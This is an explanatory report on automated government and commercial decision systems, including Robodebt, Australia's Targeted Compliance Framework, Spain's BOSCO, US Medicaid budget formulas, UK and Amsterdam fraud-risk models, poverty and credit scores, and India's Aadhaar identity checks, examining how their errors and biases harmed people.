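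The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the government's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission criticised Scott Morrison, who introduced the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister, for misleading Cabinet. In a sealed chapter, it also referred several people to other authorities.

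Those referrals have had limited results. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed its position in 2025 after its inspector criticised how it had made that decision. The commission concluded that Morrison had relied on his department's advice.

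In 2021 the Federal Court approved a robodebt settlement worth A$1.872 billion, but nearly all of this was the refunding or cancelling of debts that people had never owed. Only A$112 million was compensation, or less than A$300 a person. Lawyers later reopened the case using evidence from the royal commission and won a second settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that this money is due before the end of 2026, and that the government planned a law to stop it from reducing anyone's benefits.

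### A law that changed while the code did not

Another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was cancelling payments unlawfully while the royal commission was still hearing evidence on Robodebt. The framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Each failure without a valid reason earns a demerit point. A person with enough points enters a "penalty zone", where after a third failure they lose the payment and must wait four weeks to get it back.

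Until April 2022, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel the payment if someone in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". An official now had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate even when the excuse was poor, such as when a job seeker missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon.

Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 lost theirs automatically under a separate provision after the department paused the main cancellations.

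The Ombudsman traced the fault to the drafting of the law. The employment department believed the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required. In April 2021, Services Australia, which runs the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss. The department replied that no processes would change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Later quality checks missed the fault because they mostly tested individual decisions and whether the software followed the department's own rules.

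Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations only in July. The Ombudsman accepted that it might not have been clear in September whether to stop the cancellations, but thought that once the department had the draft, it should have acted well before July.

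The software was only part of the cause. Officials did not consider the new discretion either, so a better program would have helped only if someone had also told them to use that discretion. An unlawful cancellation is also not necessarily a wrongful denial, because an official who considered all the circumstances might still have cancelled some of the 964 payments, though nobody knows how many.

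The problems went beyond the cancellations the Ombudsman counted. A review by the consultancy Deloitte could not confirm that the system's decisions were sound, and iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports five IT errors dating back to 2018. By October 2026 the government had invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). That is over fifty times the Ombudsman's count, presumably because the invitations also cover other kinds of cancellation.

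On 26 October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two of the paused penalties. One cancels the payments of people who do not get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported that welfare groups had asked the government not to restart the two penalties, citing unresolved legal concerns. The cancellations at the centre of the Ombudsman's first report remain paused until early 2027. The department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would not resume until the necessary safeguards were in place, and that the government had committed to human involvement in key decisions. The 2022 law also required the department to set out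 protections for people who use its digital services, but these were still in draft more than four years later.

### BOSCO: a mistake in the program

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the details into BOSCO, a program owned by the ministry for ecological transition. BOSCO checks government records and reports whether the household qualifies.

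Civio, a Spanish group that campaigns for open government, had built an online tool to help people apply and learned that BOSCO was refusing some who qualified. In 2018 it asked the ministry for the program's technical documents and source code. It obtained the specification and some test results, compared them with the regulations, and found that BOSCO would wrongly refuse some people on widows' pensions and some large families. The program's errors affected thousands of vulnerable people.

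Civio could find these errors without the code because they were visible in the specification. But the specification showed only what the ministry had asked for. The programmers might have made other mistakes when they built the software, and nobody outside the government could check.

The ministry refused to release the code, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts upheld the refusal. Civio appealed to the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo), which agreed in November 2024 to decide whether the public could have the code (Civio, *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake*, 2025). In *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), the court ordered the government to give Civio the code, holding that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities. According to Observacom's summary of the ruling,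 the state could not use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

In *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, Wisner Glusko calls the decision a turning point. It may well be one for researchers and campaigners, who can now ask for the code behind other Spanish benefits. It is less useful to households that cannot pay their electricity bills, because the case took seven years and the ruling does not itself restore anyone's discount.

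### Formulas that left out what people needed

The Arkansas algorithm that cut home-care hours replaced the judgement of nurses, who had visited people and decided how much help each needed. Under the new system, called Resource Utilization Groups, an assessor filled in a fixed questionnaire and software sorted the person into a group with a set number of hours. Nurses could no longer add time for a need that the groups did not capture. The state could reasonably argue that two people with the same answers should get the same care, but they might differ in ways the answers did not show.

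Disabled residents who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour, finding that they were likely to win but not that the formula was wrong (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017, summarised by Justia). They won in 2018, when a judge struck down the rule because the state had not given the public proper notice of it, much as Citron had argued ten years earlier. The case also uncovered ordinary coding mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes.

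Replacing a bad formula does not ensure that the next one will be better. Arkansas replaced its first system with a simpler one that classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the first system.

More is known about Idaho's formula because a federal court examined it in detail. The state used it to set yearly Medicaid budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived outside institutions. In 2012 some of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Their complaint, which Courthouse News published, alleged unexplained cuts of up to 42%.

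An assessor visited each person and ticked boxes on a form of about six pages, covering matters such as hearing, mobility, feeding and living situation. For using the toilet, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance or total support. The software started everyone in a given year from a fixed sum and added or subtracted a set amount for each answer:

budget = starting sum + adjustment for answer 1 + adjustment for answer 2 + …

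To calculate one woman's care budget for 2011-12, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. This made $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments, and she had to plan a year's care within the final figure. A formula like this cannot account for a need that it has no input for, and people make the same complaint about Australia's aged care assessment tool.

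The state derived the adjustments from poor past records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) says the state began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one listed a person's budget as $24 million. The state built the final formula from 733 records, or 21% of the original set. (The court says that 66% went unused, which fits only if the first 1,300 are excluded.) One region was also underrepresented.

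Idaho replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound formula, and that the average participant spent less than their budget. Even if both were true, the formula could still fail people with unusual needs. The state's own staff estimated that it gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people. When Idaho still allowed a human to reconsider budgets, 62% of those reconsidered went up. That rate can't be applied to all budgets, since people with a bad result were presumably more likely to ask. The state had never checked how many people received too little. A programme manager said that the state had meant to test the formula regularly, but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

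The court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It told Idaho to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a better formula and to test it regularly, but did not require the formula to be perfect.

Assessors used a booklet to score people's abilities and behaviour, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Idaho would not allow the booklet into appeal hearings because a publisher owned the copyright. The court found this unconstitutional as well, since people could not prove a scoring error without the scores. Idaho later considered a different assessment whose publisher kept the manual from Medicaid recipients, and a judge rejected that too in 2023, the ACLU of Idaho reports.

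The two sides settled in 2016, but Idaho was slow to produce a replacement. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the process. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has yet to introduce a fair system.

### Why one fault affects everyone in the same position

When a rule is misread in code, as the Dutch rule on students' travel expenses was, the error affects everyone the rule covers, and there is no colleague in another office who applies the rule correctly and might notice the difference. Because each extra decision costs very little, an agency may also start making far more of them, as Australia did with Robodebt. A fault in data, code or policy that produces the same wrong result in many cases is a systemic error.

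This uniformity also makes the fault easier to prove. One worked example that anyone can repeat is enough to show that averaging creates false debts, whereas showing that a hundred caseworkers each made a different mistake means reading a hundred files. Courts can also hear all the claims together. In Idaho, 16 people represented everyone in the programme. Citron had feared that courts would weigh the cost of examining software against the value of one person's benefits, but the Idaho court ordered the state to pay $400,234 of the plaintiffs' legal fees, including for work on understanding the formula.

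The error can also be easier to correct, because the agency can search its database for everyone the rule affected. Australia could refund Robodebt payments without hearing hundreds of thousands of appeals, and Spain could run refused applications through a corrected version of BOSCO. This works only when a computer can calculate the correct answer. No program can determine which of the 964 job seekers an official would have spared. Idaho could restore people's old budgets while the case went on, but it could not calculate the right ones without a working formula.

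## Scores that estimate fraud, need or credit risk

When organisations have to make a decision without knowing whether a claim is false, how much a family without payslips has to live on, or whether a tenant will pay next year's rent, they often use a risk score to estimate the answer, because no database records it. This differs from using a rule to calculate an entitlement from facts an agency already has.

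### How a score is built

The builder starts with past cases, such as old benefit claims. Each case needs an outcome label (say, "overpaid" or "correct") and a set of features, which are facts about the claimant such as age or savings. A computer then searches for the combination of features that best separates the two labels. The result is a model, a formula that turns a new claimant's features into a score. The agency chooses a threshold and an action for everyone who scores above it, such as a review or a refusal.

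The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published the outline of one such formula in DWP's *Appendix A*. It estimates how much a housing benefit award is likely to fall:

expected reduction = chance the claim ends × award + chance the award falls × likely size of the fall

If a £100 award has a 5% chance of ending and a 10% chance of falling by £20, its expected reduction is £7. The model estimates these chances from features including the claimant's age, gender, savings, tenancy and number of dependants.

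The threshold determines who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong, and suspends every flagged claim until the claimant sends evidence. Suppose also that one in ten of the eligible people it flags cannot send it in time and loses the benefit.

| Threshold | Wrong claims found | Wrong claims missed | Eligible people flagged | Eligible people who lose the benefit |
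|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 350 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 100 more wrong claims, but 140 more eligible people lose their benefit. Taxpayers pay for the wrong claims that are missed, but claimants bear the loss from wrongful denials, so an agency that reports only its savings will tend to set the threshold too low. A lender faces a similar choice, but it loses its own money when a borrower defaults, and it rarely learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

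In practice, the number of available staff may determine the score threshold for review. DWP flagged the 400,000 housing benefit claims with the highest scores for review, and told councils with spare capacity to continue down the list. A threshold set this way flags the same number of claims regardless of how many are wrong.

### Where the errors come from

Labels taken from past investigations record what officials found among the people they chose to investigate. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and 5% of claims are wrong in both. Officials check 400 people in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 20 and 5 wrong claims. If the model's builder labels everyone else "correct", the first district appears to have four times as many wrong claims, so investigators who follow the model's scores return there. Checking some people at random helps prevent this, because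 the labels then include people who would not have been chosen by officials or through the model's scores.

The label can also record the wrong event. DWP allowed councils to count a housing benefit review as successful if the claimant lost the benefit for not replying. A claimant whose benefit ended through this kind of procedural termination may have been eligible all along. A model trained on such outcomes would partly learn to predict who will not reply to letters.

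A second source of error is the use of a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the thing of interest. American hospitals, for example, chose patients for extra care using a score that predicted their medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The score understated their illness because less money had been spent on their care. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

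The housing benefit model also predicted a proxy. DWP wanted to find changes that claimants had not reported, but the model predicted any ending or reduction of an award. People in supported accommodation got high scores because their claims were large and ended two to three times as often as other claims. Many of them had presumably moved out and told the council. DWP noticed this and let councils skip such cases if they had reviewed them recently.

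Even with perfect labels and no proxy, a score describes a group. If a claimant's score is 0.6 and the model is accurate, about 60 of every 100 people with those features have a wrong claim. The agency cannot tell from the model whether this claimant is one of the other 40. A caseworker could find out by checking the bank statements, so a score does less harm if the agency uses it to choose which claims to check rather than to decide them.

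### The UK housing benefit model

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties campaign group, claims in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that a DWP algorithm wrongly flagged over 200,000 people. The group obtained three years of results from DWP. These showed that only one in three of the people reviewed was getting the wrong amount, compared with two in three in the pilot.

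The 200,000 are people whose review found that their benefit was correct. The model looked for changes in entitlement for any reason, so not all of them were accused of fraud, and most presumably kept their money. The figure may undercount wrong flags, because it would leave out eligible people whose benefit ended when they did not reply. Big Brother Watch put the cost of the unnecessary reviews at £4.4 million, or about £22 each, not including the claimants' time.

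Big Brother Watch's *Computer says no* (2025) describes a mother of three in London, whom it calls Maya, who lost her housing benefit in 2021. She built up about £20,000 in rent arrears, and the council tried to evict her. Three years later it admitted its mistake and paid her £19,281. Her lawyers believe that an algorithm led to the decision, but this has not been established.

DWP declined to comment when the figures came out because an election campaign was under way. Its best defence is probably that reviews that find an error one time in three may still be much better than random checks. But nobody can tell how much better without the error rate among randomly chosen claims. The errors are also expensive. Overpayments made up 6.2% of housing benefit spending in 2025-26, or roughly £750 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

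The model did not help councils find people who were owed more, though a council may notice an underpayment when it reviews a claim. DWP counted only reductions in benefit because it estimated that unreported reductions were far larger than unreported increases, and thought that including both would complicate the measure. Across all DWP benefits, claimants received £4.9 billion less in 2025-26 than they were eligible for.

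### The universal credit model and its fairness analysis

DWP has a separate machine-learning model for universal credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment but can request an advance, which they later repay. Fraudsters exploited these advances when DWP first took requests online. Since May 2022 the model has scored requests, and those above a threshold go to a caseworker before any money is paid. The caseworker does not know whether a case came from the model or another check. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP also sends caseworkers some low-scoring requests as a control and feeds the outcomes back into the model.

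DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in July 2025, analyses the model's fairness. For each group, it compares how often the model flagged a request with how often the caseworker then refused it. A value of 1 means the group is no different from its comparison group on this measure.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
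| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model's clearest fault concerns older applicants. People aged 55 to 65 were nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were correct only slightly more than half as often. The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. Their flags were about as accurate as other applicants', but they were flagged so much more often that those with genuine requests were more than twice as likely to have to prove them genuine.

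DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but decided to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. DWP could not test for race, disability or most other characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions.

A regulator that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK later investigated, but closed its inquiry after DWP showed it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). The model nevertheless flagged foreign applicants more than twice as often, presumably because other features, such as a short history in British records, are more common among them.

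Claimants whose advances were approved after a flag typically waited one extra day. DWP previously made every claimant attend an appointment, so the model has spared most people a check. DWP also found the model 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a control sample. (It describes the sample as half high-risk and half low-risk requests, which taken literally would cap the ratio at 2, so it presumably reweighted the results.) But DWP did not publish the underlying fraud rates, so the share of flags that were correct is unknown. It would be just under 9% if 3% of ordinary requests were fraudulent, and 58% if 20% were.

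The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has saved little money with its model for detecting fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model led caseworkers to reject about 7,000 requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25 alone. DWP says its wider controls prevented much more fraud. It has not worked out what the model costs.

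In October 2026 a minister told Parliament that DWP does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). This is consistent with DWP's use of the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker, not an investigator. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November DWP was testing another model to choose existing universal credit claims for review, with staff making every decision.

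### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most to build a fair fraud score. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just shown how much damage a bad one could do. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, which would replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year.

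The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, tested it for bias, and consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, who got some features removed but still opposed the project. They thought the project was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

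Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Journalists who obtained the model and its results published the figures for its first version in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

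| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Under the model, non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch. When these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures at once. The same problem appeared in the DWP analysis, where flags on foreign applicants were as accurate as flags on others but much more frequent.

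Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that wrongful investigations would fall equally on each group. It reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating counted for less, and Western ones for more. In testing, the gap between the groups nearly vanished. The reweighting made the model somewhat worse for parents, a group the city had not checked.

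In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

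Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. Extra flags are to be expected from a model trained on a group in which over half the cases were positive. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may have been chance, because there were so few applications, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing. The result still shows that a model can pass a bias test on old data and fail one on new applicants.

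### Scores that estimate poverty

In many poorer countries most people work without payslips, so officials cannot check their incomes. A proxy means test estimates how poor a household is from things an official can see or ask about. Statisticians use a spending survey of several thousand households to fit a model that predicts spending from features such as the roof, the number of children and the livestock. Officials then collect the same information from everyone else and pay the households whose predicted spending is low enough.

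These predictions can be inaccurate. Jordan's Takaful cash programme ranked families on 57 indicators, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that owning a car could count against a family that struggled to afford fuel. *A Poor Means Test?* (2018), by the economists Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle, tested the method on surveys from nine African countries. When the target was the poorest 20% of households, the standard version missed 81% of them on average, and 48% of the households it selected were not in that group. It missed so many because its predictions cluster around the average, so it overestimates what the poorest households spend and places few of them below the poverty line.

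One alternative to a proxy means test is to hold meetings at which villagers rank each other from richest to poorest. Vivi Alatas and colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages, published in 2012. The test misclassified about 30% of households as above or below the poverty line. The meetings misclassified about 33%, but left people more satisfied. The villagers seemed to have a different idea of poverty from the economists, who measured it by spending alone, so some of the rankings counted as errors may have been right by the villagers' own standard.

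Another alternative is to pay everyone. Suppose a village has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and $20,000 a month to give away. Paying everyone gives each household $20, so the poor receive $4,000 in total and nobody is left out. If a proxy means test instead selects 200 households, and half of them are not poor, each selected household gets $100. The poor receive $10,000 in total, but 100 poor households get nothing.

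Whether targeted or universal payments are better depends on how one weighs larger payments to some poor families against the exclusion of others. In a 2018 paper using data from Indonesia and Peru, Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken found that targeted payments improved overall welfare considerably more, despite their errors. Brown and colleagues found that in Africa, universal payments, or payments based only on the age and make-up of the household, reduced poverty as much, or nearly as much, as payments targeted by a proxy means test. The findings probably differ partly because targeting gains less where the household features in the data predict spending poorly. A simple rule also lets families see for themselves whether they qualify.

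### Credit and tenant scores

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to fall seriously behind on a debt. It is usually based on a credit bureau's file of reports from lenders. Phone companies use these files too, because a customer on a contract gets a handset before paying for it.

An error in a credit file, such as a stranger's debt or a repaid loan listed as unpaid, can lower a person's score. The most careful measurement is a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, in which 1,001 people went through their reports with expert help and disputed what they thought was wrong. About one in five had an error that a bureau then corrected, but only about one in twenty saw a score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100. In a 2024 project by the magazine Consumer Reports, 44% of some 4,300 volunteers found a mistake and 27% found a serious one. These figures are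 less reliable, since people who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer and nobody checked their findings.

Lenders refuse other people because their credit files contain too little information. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that in 2020 about 7 million adults had no credit record, and about 25 million more had one too thin or too old to score. A lender may turn away both a person who has paid rent in cash for twenty years and one who has never paid rent, because it can't tell them apart from their files.

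When people with thin credit files do have a score, it is less reliable. In a study of US mortgages, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that scores predicted default less well for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files held less information. They estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would roughly halve the gap in approval rates between these borrowers and others. Redesigning the model would not achieve this, because it would not add the missing information.

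Landlords buy similar scores, often based on credit files and court records. In 2020, Adam Porton, Ashley Gromis and Matthew Desmond examined 3.6 million eviction court records from 12 US states and found that 22% misstated or left unclear what had happened to the tenant. A tenant who won in court can therefore look like one who was evicted.

A tenant score can also be misleading when the records behind it are correct. Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 with a good reference from her landlord of 17 years and a government voucher that would have covered much of the rent. The screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324, below the landlord's threshold of 443. She and other tenants sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and left out the voucher, which made the rent much more likely to be paid than her past debts suggested. SafeRent settled in 2024 for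 about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed not to give landlords scores for voucher holders for five years.

If several lenders or landlords buy the same score, a person refused by one can be refused by the others too. The score may therefore matter more than any one provider's decision. This is partly why the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

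### Whether to predict at all

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think that many of these faults cannot be engineered away. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A score that predicts missed rent does not tell a landlord whether a payment plan would prevent it.
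- The label often differs from what the organisation cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning.
- Technical fixes do not remove the differences in how well a system works for different groups.
- People cannot effectively contest a prediction.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

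They argue that these problems are so common that developers should have to show their system avoids them before anyone uses it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) more mildly proposes questions for an organisation to work through before it builds a tool, including whether the data measure what it wants to predict.

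Credit and tenant scores fit the definition well, but fraud scores and proxy means tests fit it less well because they estimate something already true that an investigator could in principle check. The fourth objection therefore has less force against fraud scores and proxy means tests. The second and third objections describe much of what went wrong in Amsterdam.

Defenders of these scores usually argue that humans would do worse. A 2000 review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average, and that experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies. Most of the studies came from medicine and psychology, where the recorded outcomes are often more reliable than in a welfare office. Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers and found that they were biased against women and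 Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by ending the pilot, the city chose to go back to the caseworkers' process.

The reply is strongest when an organisation has to select people somehow and the only alternative to a score is an official's hunch. Often there are others. DWP could check advance requests at random, which would spread the burden evenly but, on its own figures, require nearly three times as many checks to find the same amount of fraud. A government can pay every family with young children instead of estimating which ones are poor. A landlord can look at whether the applicant paid the last landlord. Comparing a score only with an unaided human makes the score look better than it would if it were compared with these alternatives.

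Selection by people can also be improved, though it gets less scrutiny. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

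## Identity checks and shared scores that control many services

A household that loses housing benefit because of one council's decision can usually still use its bank account and phone. The damage is wider when many organisations depend on the same check or score. A ration shop, a bank and a phone company may all use one database to verify customers' identities, and several lenders may buy the same credit score. If the shared system is wrong about someone, going to another provider that uses it does not help.

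### How a fingerprint check rejects the right person

India's Aadhaar is the largest system of this kind. The government has given more than a billion residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face. Residents use the number to collect subsidised food, open bank accounts and buy SIM cards.

When someone enrols, an operator scans their fingers, and software turns each print into a template, a compact description of features such as the points where ridges end or split. To collect rations later, the customer gives their ID number and puts a finger on the shop's scanner. If the image is clear enough, software makes a new template and sends it over the mobile network to a central server. The server compares it with the stored template and confirms the match if the similarity score is above a threshold. Face authentication works similarly, but it often adds a liveness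 check, such as asking the person to blink, to prevent anyone from using a photograph.

An identity check can wrongly refuse the person who enrolled (a false rejection) or let through somebody else (a false acceptance). Raising the threshold for a match reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections. Customers also go home without food when the scanner breaks or the shop has no signal, so more checks fail at the counter than laboratory tests of the matching software would suggest.

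Suppose each monthly check wrongly fails 2% of people. If the failures are independent, so that failing in May doesn't make failing in June more likely, about 21.5% of people fail at least once in 12 checks (1 − 0.98^12), and nearly all of them pass the next month. But the same 2% rate can produce very different experiences, as in these three cases for 10,000 people.

| How the failures are spread | Failures in an average month | People who fail at least once a year | People who fail every month |
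|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fails 2% of the time | 200 | 2,153 | 0 |
| 100 people always fail, the rest fail 1% of the time | 199 | 1,225 | 100 |
| The same 200 people always fail | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In practice, fingerprint checks tend to fail repeatedly for the same people. Years of manual work wear down fingerprint ridges, and older skin is drier and less elastic, so the scanner gets a poorer image. Fewer people ever have a problem than if failures were random, but some of them lose access for good. Trying again mostly helps people who failed by chance. An agency cannot tell how many people it has shut out from its average failure rate alone, and has to count those who fail several months in a row.

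In India's ration system, any listed member of a household can authenticate for the whole family. A widow with worn fingerprints who lives alone is therefore at more risk of losing her rations than one who lives with her son.

People also leave ration shops with nothing for reasons other than biometrics. The research group IDinsight estimated in 2018 that problems with Aadhaar kept about 2.2% of ration recipients in rural Rajasthan from getting their food in a given month, while other problems, such as shops with no stock, affected about 6.5%.

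### Food rations in Jharkhand

India introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops largely to reduce leakage, the difference between the grain the government releases and the grain households receive. The best evidence on whether this worked comes from the eastern state of Jharkhand, where Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the reform with the state's cooperation in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. The study covered 132 sub-districts, home to about 15 million recipients. The state randomly chose 87 to begin requiring authentication in 2016 and 45 to begin later, so the researchers could compare what households in the two groups received.

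Authentication alone did not measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before, but collecting rations cost households about 17% more in time and money. The roughly 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment received about 10% less. Their problem was a missing link between two records rather than worn fingerprints, so the experiment does not separately measure the harm from false rejections.

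The lack of any effect on leakage makes sense if shopkeepers were mainly giving customers less than they recorded. A fingerprint shows that the right person came to the shop, but the shopkeeper can still record a sale of 25 kg and hand over 22 kg.

In July 2017 the state began using the sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop, under a policy called reconciliation. Previously, if a shop received 10,000 kg of grain and its device recorded sales of 8,000 kg, the state still sent another 10,000 kg the next month. Under reconciliation, it assumed the shop still had 2,000 kg and sent only 8,000 kg. An honest shopkeeper would still have enough grain for the customers, but one who had already sold the 2,000 kg on the black market would not.

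The amount of grain the state released fell sharply. Most of the fall was in leakage, but households also received less. The state had counted grain that shops should have had left over from earlier months, so some shops had large recorded stocks but little actual grain. The state suspended the policy after a few months. Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the estimates of its effects compare the months before and after, which is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

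Muralidharan and colleagues found that corruption fell over the whole period, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point. Jean Drèze and co-authors object in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that summaries of the study implied that the experiment had shown that authentication reduced leakage. They are right that it had not, but reconciliation depended on the electronic sales records, so authentication may have helped indirectly. A state could still have kept such records without refusing food to anyone whose fingerprint check failed.

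### India's rules since 2025

In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for subsidies and welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it. A law passed the next year let banks and phone companies use it if the customer agreed. In January 2025 the government let private firms in other sectors apply to use Aadhaar authentication for services in the public interest. A false rejection can therefore affect more services than it could a few years ago.

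Food ration rules have also become stricter. Under an order from July 2025, households must repeat an electronic identity check every five years, and the state suspends a ration card that nobody has used for six months. The second rule is meant to find people who have died, moved or no longer need the food. But it can also suspend the card of someone who tried to buy food and failed the fingerprint check six months in a row, and reactivating the card involves another electronic check.

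The Supreme Court moved in the other direction in April 2025. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* describes how Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open an account at an ICICI Bank branch in July 2023. Staff insisted that she blink for the camera, which she could not do. The step is part of "Know Your Customer" (KYC), the identity checks that banks, phone companies and others must carry out. Staff could see that she was alive and present in the branch, but the procedure accepted only a blink as proof.

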